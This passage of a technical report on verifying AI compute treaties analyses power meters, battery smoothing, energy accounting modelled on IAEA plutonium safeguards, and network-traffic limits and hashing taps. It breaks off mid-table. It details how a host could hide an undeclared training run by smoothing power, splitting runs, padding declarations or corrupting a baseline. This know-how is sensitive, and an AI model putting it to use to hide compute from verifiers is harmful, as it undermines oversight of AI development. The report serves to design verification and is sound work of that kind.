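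The tracker might do better than this, since it searches only a narrow band of frequencies. It would do worse if the inference servers fluctuated together at frequencies close to the training cadence.

A run's share of the measured load also depends on where the verifier draws the boundary. A run that fills one hall at Meta's site accounts for all of that hall's load but only 5% of the site's. A run on 20% of the site would use about 16,600 chips. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that each GB200 does the work of 2.4 H100s, so at the H100 training speed assumed earlier, that run would reach 10²⁶ operations in 73 days. A run on 20% of one hall would need about four years to do the same.

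If 20% is the limit of what a verifier can rely on, a single site meter could miss a forbidden run that hall meters would detect. The host might respond by spreading the run over all twenty halls. The same rhythm would then appear in every hall at once. A verifier could look for this shared rhythm, but no one has yet tried to.

### What a rival can no longer read

Rack meters reveal which racks work together on a job and when each job starts and stops. They also help a rival work out which racks hold AI chips, storage or network equipment. A hall meter hides nearly all of this. When one rack of chips goes from off to full power, the load of a 7.5-megawatt hall rises by only 0.7%, so an experiment on a few dozen chips can't be distinguished from the other fluctuations.

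At least one company treats some of this detail as secret. Ardestani and colleagues published power figures for the whole site and a typical rack, but withheld those for several network components as confidential.

Faults that slow a synchronized run are easier to detect with a hall meter. When the Meta team lowered the power limit of a single server, the rest of the job also drew less power because it had to wait for that server. A hall meter may therefore show that something slowed the run, but not where.

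A fault that stops the whole run is obvious at the hall meter. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) scaled a real training record up to a 40-megawatt cluster. During one computing fault, power fell at 194 megawatts per second.

### One hall meter or many rack meters

The parties could instead put a meter on every rack and release only the sum. That sum leaves out cooling, which a meter on the hall's main supply would include. Meta planned for 300 kilowatts of cooling and other mechanical equipment on each 3-megawatt switchboard, and in summer the load sometimes exceeded its estimates. A verifier can't subtract a fixed amount for cooling from the hall meter's reading, because the host controls the fans and could use them to disguise computation, as Kimpson and colleagues warn.

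The sum of the rack readings can be very precise if the meters' errors are independent. With 2,300 rack meters that each have a random error of 1%, the error in the total is about 0.02%. But an error that all the meters share doesn't shrink. Meta found that its racks' built-in power readings were consistently too high when it compared them with an oscilloscope and with sensors on the panels that feed the racks. It now corrects the rack readings to match the panels. A treaty verifier would use its own rack meters but would need a similar check.

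The rack meters must also take their readings at the same moment, or the training rhythm will cancel in the sum. The formula for misaligned chips applies here too, with *σ* as the spread of the meters' clocks. The sum keeps 95% of a 1 Hz swing when the spread is 0.05 seconds, but only 29% when it is 0.25 seconds. A clause that calls for summed rack readings should specify how closely the clocks must agree as well as how often the meters take readings.

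Meta's built-in readings would fail this test for a second reason. Its power supplies average their readings over one second, and its monitoring system logs the result only every few seconds.

A hall meter helps the verifier because it measures the power of any undeclared rack, which a sum of declared racks leaves out. Using both hall and rack meters would expose the difference, provided the verifier has a good estimate of cooling power and cable losses.

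For the host, the main drawback of rack meters is that they produce a detailed record before the readings are summed. The host has to trust the summing device not to leak that record, and the verifier has to trust it to add correctly. A hall meter produces no rack-level record that could leak, but the verifier can't ask for one when it suspects a violation.

### Batteries between the chips and the meter

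Even a fast, accurate hall meter may record no rhythm if equipment has already smoothed the load. Hosts may install this equipment to meet grid-connection limits on power swings, such as those that *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes, so a flat power record is not evidence of cheating.

In the hypothetical hall that alternates between 10 megawatts for 0.6 seconds and 7 megawatts for 0.4 seconds, a battery could hold the supply at a steady 8.8 megawatts. It would provide 1.2 megawatts while the chips compute and absorb 1.8 megawatts while they synchronize. It would store and release only 0.2 kilowatt-hours per cycle, but it would repeat that cycle every second for months. According to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), the backup batteries that data centers already have are not meant for sustained, repeated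 smoothing, so a host would probably install dedicated ones.

Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that puts a battery and an electrical filter between a rack and its supply. It limits how fast the power drawn from the supply can change, in this case to 10% of the rack's rated power per second. For a limit of *R* per second, the battery system lets through this share of a swing with frequency *f*:

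1 ÷ √[1 + (*f* ÷ *f*꜀)²], where *f*꜀ = *R* ÷ 2π.

With *R* at 0.1, *f*꜀ is 0.016 Hz. A 1 Hz rhythm keeps 1.6% of its swing, and the rhythm of a ten-second step keeps 16%. The effect is similar to averaging the power over about the previous ten seconds, except that it happens before the current reaches the meter.

The tracker might still detect what is left of the training rhythm. It compares each frequency with the others in the same record, so weakening them all equally doesn't hinder it until the meter's own noise dominates. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the background around the rhythm had roughly 1,000 times the signal power of the meter noise. The prototype would reduce signal power at 1 Hz about 4,000-fold, putting that background below the noise. The rhythm is stronger than the background, so a very precise meter might still pick it up.

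Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested this kind of smoothing, but they did test a filter that weakens a narrower range of frequencies. Removing half the swing barely changed the detection rate, but removing 90% or more near the middle of the cadence range cut it to between 45% and 63%.

Batteries look much cheaper than the disguise in the previous section, which required 93% more computation. The prototype doesn't slow training, and its parts cost about $0.35 per watt, or $35 million for a 100-megawatt site. Jensen and colleagues put the cost of the parts at less than 1.25% of the price of a GB200 rack.

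### Smoothing inside the chip

Meta smooths its power draw with software that gives chips meaningless calculations during pauses in training. These can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed a training run's power pulses across the whole site and slowed the work by less than 3%. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar "power burner" mode from Nvidia, which makes power fall more gradually when a job ends.

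Moving the meter closer to the chips doesn't undo this smoothing, because the chips now draw steadier power. It isn't clear how well the method would work against a treaty meter. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a host that raised its power during pauses, the tracker still detected every run at the settings they tried. Meta's routine monitoring takes a reading every one to three seconds, which is too slow to rule out a small one-second ripple.

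For every other kind of smoothing, the verifier can recover the rhythm by choosing the right position.

| What smooths the load | Where it sits | Where a meter can still record a one-second rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless calculations | In the chips | Possibly nowhere |
| Capacitors that cover up to 60 milliseconds | In the rack's power supply | Anywhere, because they are too small to flatten it |
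| Battery and filter for each rack | Between the rack and the hall's supply | On the chip side of the battery, or on the battery |
| Battery for a hall | At the hall's supply | On the racks, or on the battery |
| Battery for the site | At the substation | On the halls or racks, or on the battery |

Kimpson and colleagues suggest metering the battery itself as an alternative to putting a meter between the battery and the chips. To flatten the load, the battery has to charge and discharge at the training cadence, so a meter on it would pick up that cadence. If one battery serves a whole hall, the verifier needs only one extra meter. If every rack has its own battery, Meta's site would need about 2,300 meters, and the host would again have to accept a detailed record of each rack.

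### What smoothing does to each treaty question

Batteries that store a few seconds of power hardly affect a cap on energy, because hourly totals at the hall stay nearly the same apart from battery losses. Filling pauses with meaningless calculations is a bigger problem. In the hypothetical hall, filling every pause would raise average power from 8.8 to 10 megawatts and energy use by 14%. If a treaty caps computation, the host could claim that the extra energy went to smoothing when it went to hidden work, and the power record alone wouldn't show whether the claim was true.

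The best place to meter a shutdown is the hall's supply, because the reading covers every rack, including any the host failed to declare. Backup batteries could keep chips running for a few minutes without drawing on that supply, but recharging them would add to a later total. In a hall that also contains ordinary computers, the verifier would need meters on the racks of AI chips as well, because one rack drawing 49 kilowatts is easy to miss in the hall's total.

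This most weakens the verifier's ability to tell training from inference. The clause should place the meter between any battery and the chips, or add a meter to the battery itself, and require the host to give notice before installing new smoothing equipment. If the batteries are inside the racks, synchronized rack meters that report only their combined power would preserve the rhythm of the power draw without showing the verifier what each rack is doing. If the host smooths power in software, the verifier may need evidence other than power measurements.

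An undeclared run in a smoothed hall still uses energy and changes the hall's load when it starts and ends. The prototype spreads a sudden change over about 30 seconds, so even one-minute averages would show a large run starting. They would also show a large inference job starting. Without the rhythm to tell the two apart, the verifier would have to compare the change in load with the work the host had declared.

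## Finding a run that nobody declared

The host declares the jobs it ran. The verifier predicts how much energy those jobs should have used and compares the prediction with the hall's metered energy use. If the hall used more than predicted, either the prediction was wrong or something else was running.

### The energy left over

Suppose a hall can draw 20 megawatts, and the host declares jobs that should draw 12 megawatts on average, including cooling. The verifier's prediction has a standard error of 3%, or 0.36 megawatts, so in an honest hall about two-thirds of readings fall within 0.36 megawatts of it. The verifier tests

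remainder = measured power − predicted power of the declared jobs.

Suppose the host secretly trains a model on about 360 H100 chips in the same hall, which adds 0.5 megawatts. In 60 days the run uses 0.72 gigawatt-hours and, on the H100 assumptions used earlier, performs about 7 × 10²³ operations. It would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest cap in the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, after 82 days. The run is only 4% of the hall's load, and nobody has tested the search for a training rhythm on a run that makes up less than 20%.

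On a single day, the run raises the remainder by 1.4 standard errors. A hall with no undeclared run would show a remainder at least that large about one day in twelve, so one day's figure is weak evidence of an undeclared run.

The verifier could count chip-hours instead of energy, as Baker and colleagues suggest. It would work out how many chip-hours the declared jobs needed, assuming that the host's engineers are efficient. If it assumes that the chips run at 40% of top speed, a declared run of 10²⁵ operations should take 7.0 million H100 chip-hours. A host that reaches 45% can finish the run in 6.2 million and use the other 0.8 million for more than 10²⁴ hidden operations. An honest host that reaches only 35% would have a million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a host become more efficient.

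### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar test for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, calls the unexplained quantity material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (stock at the start + material received − material sent out) − stock at the end.

If a site holds only items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. At plants that handle powders and liquids, it almost never is, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors combine these errors into a standard error, σ, and typically investigate when MUF is more than two or three times σ. They generally choose the limit so that the false-alarm rate is about 1%.

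The IAEA expects a σ of 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that reprocesses plutonium. A reprocessing plant that handled 1,000 kilograms of plutonium between two stocktakings would have a σ of 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb. Even good accounting can therefore miss an important loss at a large plant. The 3% error in the example is three times the 1% expected at a reprocessing plant.

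The IAEA also has a method closer to metering a data center. At some research reactors, its instruments measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much power the reactor has produced. This can reveal whether the operator has used the reactor to make undeclared nuclear material.

### When watching longer helps

The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which stay the same. Repeating a measurement reduces only random errors. For the hall, if one part of the prediction error changes independently each day and another part never changes, the standard error of the average remainder after *n* days is

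√(σ_constant² + σ_daily² ÷ *n*).

The table shows the smallest constant hidden load that the verifier would detect 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In each column, the total error on a single day is 3% of the declared 12 megawatts.

| Days watched | All errors independent from day to day | One percentage point of constant error | All error constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 MW | 1.43 MW | 1.43 MW |
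| 7 | 0.54 MW | 0.70 MW | 1.43 MW |
| 30 | 0.26 MW | 0.54 MW | 1.43 MW |
| 60 | 0.18 MW | 0.51 MW | 1.43 MW |

If the errors are independent, the verifier could detect the 0.5-megawatt run in about nine days. If one percentage point of the error is constant, the verifier would only just detect the run by day 60. If all the error is constant, the chance of detecting the run would stay at 17% from the first day to the last.

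Much of the error in predicting a real hall's energy use would probably be constant. Kimpson and colleagues found that A100s of the same model differed by 2 to 3% in energy per operation. Across the roughly 8,600 chips that 12 megawatts can run, these differences would almost cancel out if they were independent. But if the verifier predicts energy by rerunning jobs on one chip of its own, that chip's difference from the average affects every prediction. Averaging reruns on nine chips would cut a 3% error to 1%, and using 100 chips would cut it to 0.3%.

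Clock speed is harder to deal with. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a host could use it to change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, so a verifier that doesn't know the clock speed can't get close to 3%.

If one declared job fills the hall for 60 days and the verifier misjudges its energy use, the same error appears in all 60 daily figures. The verifier's errors have more chances to cancel when the hall runs many different jobs.

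A constant prediction error cancels out when the verifier compares the same hall at different times. If the remainder was 0.2 megawatts last week and is 0.7 this week, something has added half a megawatt. In the table's middle case, about 15 days of figures from before the run and 15 from after it began would be enough to detect it. The host could avoid a sudden jump in the remainder by increasing the hidden load gradually, starting it together with a large declared job, or having it running before the treaty takes effect.

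### Deciding day by day

A verifier that tested each day separately at a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a 45% chance of accusing an honest host at least once in 60 days. It could instead test only the yearly total, but by then the run would be over. Nuclear accountants face the same choice. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) compares a yearly test of cumulative material unaccounted for (MUF) with sequential tests, which either raise an alarm or continue after each new figure.

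One of these is Page's test, which keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero. Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr (2014), in *Incorporation of Page's Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model*, describe it as effective against both sudden and gradual losses. For the hall, the daily remainder has a standard error of 8.6 megawatt-hours, and the hidden run adds 12 megawatt-hours a day. The verifier could subtract half that amount each day:

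new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's remainder − 6).

In a hall with no hidden run, the sum keeps falling back toward zero, while the hidden run raises it by about 6 megawatt-hours a day. If the verifier sets the alarm at 43 megawatt-hours and the errors are independent, a standard approximation predicts that detecting the run will take about eight days on average, with a false alarm roughly once every 14 years.

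A constant prediction error makes this test unreliable. If honestly declared jobs always use 3% more energy than predicted, the sum rises by 2.6 megawatt-hours a day and triggers a false alarm in about 17 days. If they always use 3% less, the hidden run raises the remainder to only 3.4 megawatt-hours a day, which is too little to ever trigger the alarm.

A remainder with an innocent explanation can also build up for years. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that 154 pounds (about 70 kilograms) of missing plutonium at Japan's Tokai-Mura plant had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle the material. That is almost nine times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

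When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site, and only then ask for more intrusive access. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a host can't commit a serious violation through many small, ambiguous ones.

### Hourly, daily or monthly totals

The next table compares three reporting intervals for the same run. It assumes that errors are constant within each day and independent between days, which is the most favorable case for the verifier.

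| Reporting interval | Smallest run that one figure reveals | Time to detect the 0.5 MW run | What the host must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 MW | About 9 days | The work done in each hour, and so when jobs start and stop |
| 1 day | 1.4 MW | About 9 days | The work done each day |
| 30 days | 0.26 MW | 16 to 46 days, depending on when the run starts | The work done each month |

Hourly figures would reveal an undeclared run of 1.4 megawatts or more within an hour, but they would reveal the 0.5-megawatt run no sooner than daily figures. They can also show a sudden rise in power when no declared job started, though the host can prevent this by starting the undeclared run at the same time as a declared job. Monthly figures reveal the least about the host's schedule and can still detect the 0.5-megawatt run before it ends. With a constant 3% error, none of these intervals reliably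 reveals that run.

The last column matters because the declarations must be as detailed as the meter readings. If a host has to declare when a job started, reporting only a daily energy total does little to hide that time. The declarations could also reveal far more than the meter does. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the declarations include model weights, data and training code, which the verifier can check only through technology that keeps them confidential. Even an operation count alone would help a rival estimate the model's size.

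### Rack, hall or site

Metering a smaller area helps the verifier much more, even when the error is constant. Suppose the 20-megawatt hall has 400 racks that can draw 50 kilowatts each and average 30, and that the site has ten such halls. The hidden run fills ten racks that the host has declared empty. The table again assumes a 3% error at each boundary, independent from day to day. For the site, it also assumes that errors are independent between halls.

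| Metering boundary | Standard error | Smallest run detectable in a day | Time to detect the 0.5 MW run | What the host must declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 0.9 kW | 5 kW in one rack | 1 day | Which work ran on which rack |
| Hall | 0.36 MW | 1.4 MW | About 9 days | The hall's total work |
| Site | 1.1 MW | 4.5 MW | 82 days, after the run has ended | The site's total work |

The rack figure uses a stricter threshold than the others, so that all 400 racks together produce a false alarm on only one day in 100. A rack that should be empty but draws 50 kilowatts is obvious even if every prediction is 3% too high. If the host spread the run evenly across all 400 racks, each would draw only 1.25 kilowatts more than declared. The verifier would then have to add up the rack readings, and if the predictions for every rack had the same error, it would do no better than with a hall meter.

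Kimpson tested a monitor on a single H200 chip. It detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a hall with 8,600 chips would produce almost 1,000 false alarms an hour, so a treaty would need a much stricter rule for raising an alarm.

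Detailed accounts can also help the host. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* points out that accounting good enough to detect diversion by a plant's operator would also help the operator detect theft by insiders. Similarly, a company could learn whether employees or intruders were using its chips without permission.

### A corrupted baseline

The verifier could reduce constant error by running a known job in the hall and correcting its predictions to match the measured power. Nuclear laboratories do something similar when they measure a standard sample of known composition. But if a hidden run is already drawing 0.5 megawatts during this calibration, the verifier may count that power as part of the known job's consumption and then fail to detect the run.

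Kimpson showed how easily this can happen with his monitor. He set its alarm threshold using 340 five-second recordings from the baseline. When he added 18 recordings of training, about a minute and a half, the monitor no longer detected one form of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Testing the monitor with ordinary training didn't expose the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of those recordings.

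Leaving a permitted job out of the baseline was less dangerous, because inspectors would notice the false alarms. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. To calibrate a hall safely, inspectors would need to confirm that every chip outside the known job was off, which would briefly interrupt the host's work.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

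Inspectors can recount plutonium by clearing out the equipment and weighing what they find, as eventually happened at Tokai-Mura. Electricity can't be measured again after it is used, so a verifier that doubts last month's remainder can only reexamine the records or rerun the jobs.

A kilogram of plutonium is also the same quantity whoever handles it, but the host can change how much energy an operation takes. Because of this physical ambiguity, β, a small remainder doesn't prove that little hidden work took place.

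The host could also lie about the jobs. Suppose the hall uses 12 megawatts and the host declares 12 megawatts of work, but invented 0.5 megawatts of it to cover the hidden run. The remainder is then zero, no matter how accurate the prediction is. Scher and Thiergart therefore count only work that the verifier has confirmed, partly by rerunning some of it.

The IAEA has a formula for how many items to check. If *D* of *N* items are false and the verifier accepts a probability *q* of missing all of them, it should check about

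*N* × (1 − *q*^(1/*D*)).

If the host declares 1,000 equal jobs over the 60 days, about 42 must be false to cover the run. The verifier would have to check 54 jobs for a 90% chance of catching at least one false one, assuming that a check always exposes a false job. If the host instead exaggerated every job by about 4%, every job the verifier checked would be exaggerated, but the verifier might not be able to distinguish the exaggeration from a 3% error.

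Plants can also hide diversion by exaggerating legitimate losses, such as waste. A data center's equivalents include battery losses, crashed jobs and the meaningless calculations that smooth its power draw. The verifier would need to meter these or limit how much the host can claim for them.

### A run spread over several sites

A host could divide the run among halls so that none has a suspicious remainder. Harack and colleagues assume that splitting a run this way reduces efficiency only slightly, and they apply verification to small data centers too.

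Suppose the host spreads the 0.5-megawatt run over ten halls at different sites, each like the one in the example. Each hall's remainder rises by 0.05 megawatts, which is only 1.1 standard errors even after 60 days of measurements with independent errors. If the verifier tests the halls separately and allows a 1% chance of any false alarm across the ten, it has about a 20% chance of detecting the run. If it instead tests the sum of the ten remainders, its chance rises to 86%, because the hidden power adds up in full while the random errors partly cancel.

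To add up the remainders, the verifier needs a number from every hall, even when the remainder is negative. If hosts reported negative remainders as zero, the daily total for ten honest halls would average 1.4 megawatts, nearly three times the hidden load. The verifier also couldn't add up the remainders if a device released only "pass" or "fail" for each hall, unless the devices could combine them before releasing a result.

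The halls' figures must also cover the same days, and their errors must be reasonably independent. If the verifier used the same faulty prediction for every hall, the total error would grow in proportion to the declared work as halls were added. Using different reference chips for different sites would help keep the errors independent.

### A building with no meter

None of this works if the host moves the 360 chips to a building that the verifier doesn't know about. The search then depends on evidence from outside the building.

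Electricity supply is one source of evidence, but it is better for finding large sites than for identifying them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which a utility would notice. But factories, paper mills and large hospitals can draw as much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site drawing half a megawatt could be any of thousands of data centers, a supermarket or a cold-storage warehouse. If the site generated its own power, the utility might have no record of it.

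Satellite images have a similar limit. Harack and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation from the host to show the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but not what its computers are doing. Intercepting communications may not help either, because a training cluster exchanges gradients over an internal network that outsiders can't observe. People involved with a hidden site may know more, and Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff and employees of chip and electricity suppliers among those who could report it.

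Chip records offer the closest parallel to nuclear accounting, because chips can be counted one by one and none should be missing. If a registry lists every chip sold and inspectors can't find 360 of them, the verifier knows that something is wrong without measuring any power. It can also estimate how much computing the missing chips could do, here about 7 × 10²³ operations in 60 days.

Missing chips and unexplained energy may belong to the same run, so a treaty shouldn't allow each to reach the full cap. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall limit. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, that would leave 5 × 10²³ operations for unexplained energy at all metered sites combined. Spread over 60 days, this is an average of 0.34 megawatts under the H100 assumptions. The verifier could detect that much power in the single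 example hall if its errors were independent from day to day, but not if one percentage point of the error were constant.

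## Counting network traffic instead of reading it

A hidden training run that uses too little energy to stand out still has to move data between its chips. This traffic is so much heavier than the traffic in a hall serving users that five-minute averages may be enough to tell the two apart, whereas a power meter needs about two readings a second. Batteries that flatten a hall's power draw don't change its traffic. But a rival can infer the size of a model more directly from a byte count than from a power reading.

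### From full copies to daily totals

Network records, like power records, can be more or less detailed.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Every message, including users' text, weights and gradients | Nothing that crosses the link |
| Packet headers and times | Sender, receiver, size and time of each packet | The content |
| Flow records | Start, duration, size, sender and receiver of each transfer | Single packets |
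| Bytes per second | The amount sent each way over a link or boundary | Which chips exchanged the data |
| Bytes per day | One total each way | All timing within the day |

Encryption protects only the content. Anyone who can watch the link can still measure the size and timing of the messages.

### The size of one gradient exchange

In data parallelism, the simplest way to spread a training run across chips, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, and the groups average their gradients after each step. A gradient has one value for every weight, so each group sends about as much data as the model contains and receives as much back. Copies of a model that serve users have no gradients to average, so each one receives requests and sends answers without contacting the others.

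Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly in groups of 128 H100 chips. If each gradient value takes 16 bits, or two bytes, one exchange moves

405 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes ≈ 810 gigabytes (GB)

into each group and the same amount out. Scher and Thiergart put the length of a step at 6.2 seconds, which makes the average 131 GB per second each way. They estimate that 128 chips serving the same model would handle at most 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes (kB) per second, or about 530 kB in the time of one training step. Training therefore moves about 1.5 million times as much data.

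Real services send more than bare text. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* reports that a common format wraps each token in about 250 bytes of labels, so 256 chips serving a DeepSeek model would send 96 megabytes (MB) per second. At the same rate per chip, 128 chips would send about 300 MB in 6.2 seconds, and the gradient exchange would be only about 2,700 times larger than that.

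### Capping the traffic between groups

Scher and Thiergart suggest an interconnect limit that uses this difference. Chips would exchange data freely within groups of 128, but traffic between groups could not exceed 1 megabit per second (125 kB per second) in each direction. Inspectors could check the network equipment in person and with cameras, without seeing any code or data. Loading Llama 405B at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a faster setting that the host could use briefly, for example once every 48 hours. Each group might also need a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links.

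Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) ran a first test of the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, supervised by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They connected two servers, each with two A100 chips, and installed software that sampled the servers' network counters every 15 seconds. The software recorded the bytes and packets passing between the servers, the bytes passing between chips inside each server, and a running total. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then averaged about 20 samples at a time to get five-minute figures.

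| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training two small language models | 1 to 3 GB per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Generating video | Under 1 MB per second, with long gaps |
| Training with rare exchanges | Almost none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second |

The last job used DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone for many steps, here 500, before the two combine their results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes (TB) to about 100 GB, but the spikes still exceeded the alarm threshold of 1 MB per second. A second alarm goes off when a server sends more than 2 GB in an hour.

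Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many weaknesses. The host runs the monitoring software on its own machines and could easily falsify the figures. The software didn't cover every network port, and a cheat could send data between samples until the hourly alarm caught it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their thresholds partly by looking at graphs. They tested four chips running small models, which represent a real data hall poorly. Some kinds of training might also stay under the limit. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and LoRA, another training method, updates only a small fraction of the weights, so both may need much less traffic between groups.

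The threshold may also be too strict for some honest hosts. The pair's own estimate for 72 newer chips serving the large model DeepSeek-R1 is 1.4 MB per second, even without counting the labels around each token.

### Training that needs less traffic

Engineers have found ways to train across distant sites while exchanging less data. Scher and Thiergart cite experiments in which groups exchanged results only once every 100 steps or more, and others that compressed gradients more than 100-fold. The experiments tested the two methods separately, and tested compression only in fine-tuning, but Scher and Thiergart expect them to work together. A group using both to train Llama 405B would send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second.

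| Limit in each direction | Time for one compressed exchange | Slowdown | A 41-day run would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 kB per second (1 megabit) | 18 hours | 105 times | About 12 years |
| 1 MB per second (8 megabits) | 2.3 hours | 13 times | About 1.5 years |

The first row uses Scher and Thiergart's limit, and the second uses the threshold from the test. Confusing megabits with megabytes in a treaty clause would remove most of the protection. The slowdown figures are calculated, and further advances in compression would reduce them.

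The labels around each token cause a more immediate problem because they add to the traffic. At Cankaya's rate, 128 serving chips send 48 MB per second, which is more than this kind of training needs. A limit loose enough for that traffic would therefore let the training run at full speed. To allow a tighter limit, the host would have to send bare tokens out of the group and add the labels on an ordinary server elsewhere.

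A host could also divide the model by layers, with each group computing a few layers and passing the results on. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 groups working this way under the lower limit would process 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression made this 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

### What traffic records give away

If a hall only serves users, its byte count is mainly commercial information. The 256 chips in Cankaya's example would send out about 8.3 TB a day. At 250 bytes per token, that is 33 billion tokens, worth about $67,000 at the $2 per million tokens he assumes. A competitor could track the host's sales from the daily byte count alone.

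If the treaty permits some training, counting network traffic reveals the size of the model being trained. A rival who sees that each exchange moves 810 GB can divide by two bytes per weight and get 405 billion weights. A power record gives only the product of the model's size *N* and the number of tokens per step *B*.

Daily totals don't fully solve this if the rival also has the hall's energy total. Each step takes about 6 × *N* × *B* operations, and each group sends 2 × *N* bytes, so over any number of steps

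total operations ÷ bytes sent by one group = (6 × *N* × *B*) ÷ (2 × *N*) = 3 × *B*.

The number of steps cancels out, so the rival can estimate the batch size without knowing how long a step lasts. Hourly energy totals alone would not have revealed the batch size. The estimate assumes 16-bit gradients, a model that uses all its weights for every token, and a known method of exchanging gradients, since some methods send almost twice as many bytes as others. Any error in converting energy to operations also carries over into the estimate. Parties that negotiate power and network clauses separately could easily overlook this leak.

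Flow records show how the host divides a model among its chips. Customers who train models in the cloud often hide this from the provider, but *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) recovers it from records that the provider's network switches already collect. It first identifies the chips in each job by grouping those that exchange data. Within a job, two chips that pass transfers of a constant size hold neighboring parts of the model. Transfers of varying sizes indicate that the chips are averaging gradients, which marks the end of a training step.

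One minute of records was enough for the software to find 19 jobs among 2,880 chips. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it correctly classified every pair of communicating chips, and it reconstructed the timing of one such job to within 0.3%. It could not determine how chips inside a single machine split the work of one layer, because that traffic never reaches a switch.

A single byte count for a whole boundary omits the sender and receiver, so it doesn't reveal this map of the model. A counter inside a chip is riskier. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) reports that a chip's use of memory bandwidth revealed a model's structure, even when encryption hid the memory addresses.

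### Fingerprints for later checks

Byte counts can't show which model a hall is running. A network tap can provide evidence of that without giving the verifier the content, if it releases only a hash of each message. A hash is a short string computed from the message. The same message always gives the same hash, but recovering the message from its hash is impractical.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device for the links between a data center and the outside world. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry one either. It then hashes the content and sends the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the host can recompute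 the hashes and confirm that nothing else has leaked.

The host stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host must deliver the matching data to a secured facility, which reruns the work without showing the data to the verifier. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand.

A verifier can recover a very short message from its hash by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. If each hash covers one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, this takes at most 200,000 attempts. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. Unpredictable details in a message, such as an exact time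 the verifier doesn't know, would also protect it.

A tap at the edge of the site makes it hard to take out the results of hidden training unnoticed, though it doesn't prevent the training itself. One remaining gap is that rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same output, so the host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token it sends. In the worst case, the host of a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a 1 TB model this way in less than three days. Software that makes outputs exactly repeatable would largely close this gap.

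The gateway is still a design, though engineers have tested some of its parts. For a site with 100,000 chips, it would have to handle about 40 GB, or 320 gigabits, per second. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that a 32-core server on a 400-gigabit-per-second link kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with packets of 512 bytes or less. A service that sends one token at a time produces packets of about 200 bytes, so combining several tokens in each packet would make hashing easier as well as safer.

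Taps inside the hall could capture traffic from the training itself, but they can't store all of it. Cankaya proposes putting splitters on every link between large groups of chips, with a device that records about 0.01% of the traffic at random. A sampled piece of a gradient is nearly unique to one computation, so the verifier can compare it with a rerun of the declared job. The tap may have to store the piece itself rather than just its hash, because a rerun that differs by a single bit would produce a different hash. The parties would then need to seal the samples, which could contain some of the host's most valuable data. Cankaya estimates that this system would add 0.2 to 1.5% to the cost of the data center, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at the edge.

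### Seconds, minutes and days

For one group of 128 chips, the Llama figures give these totals in each direction:

| Interval | Ordinary training | Training with rare, compressed exchanges | Serving bare text | What a rival can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
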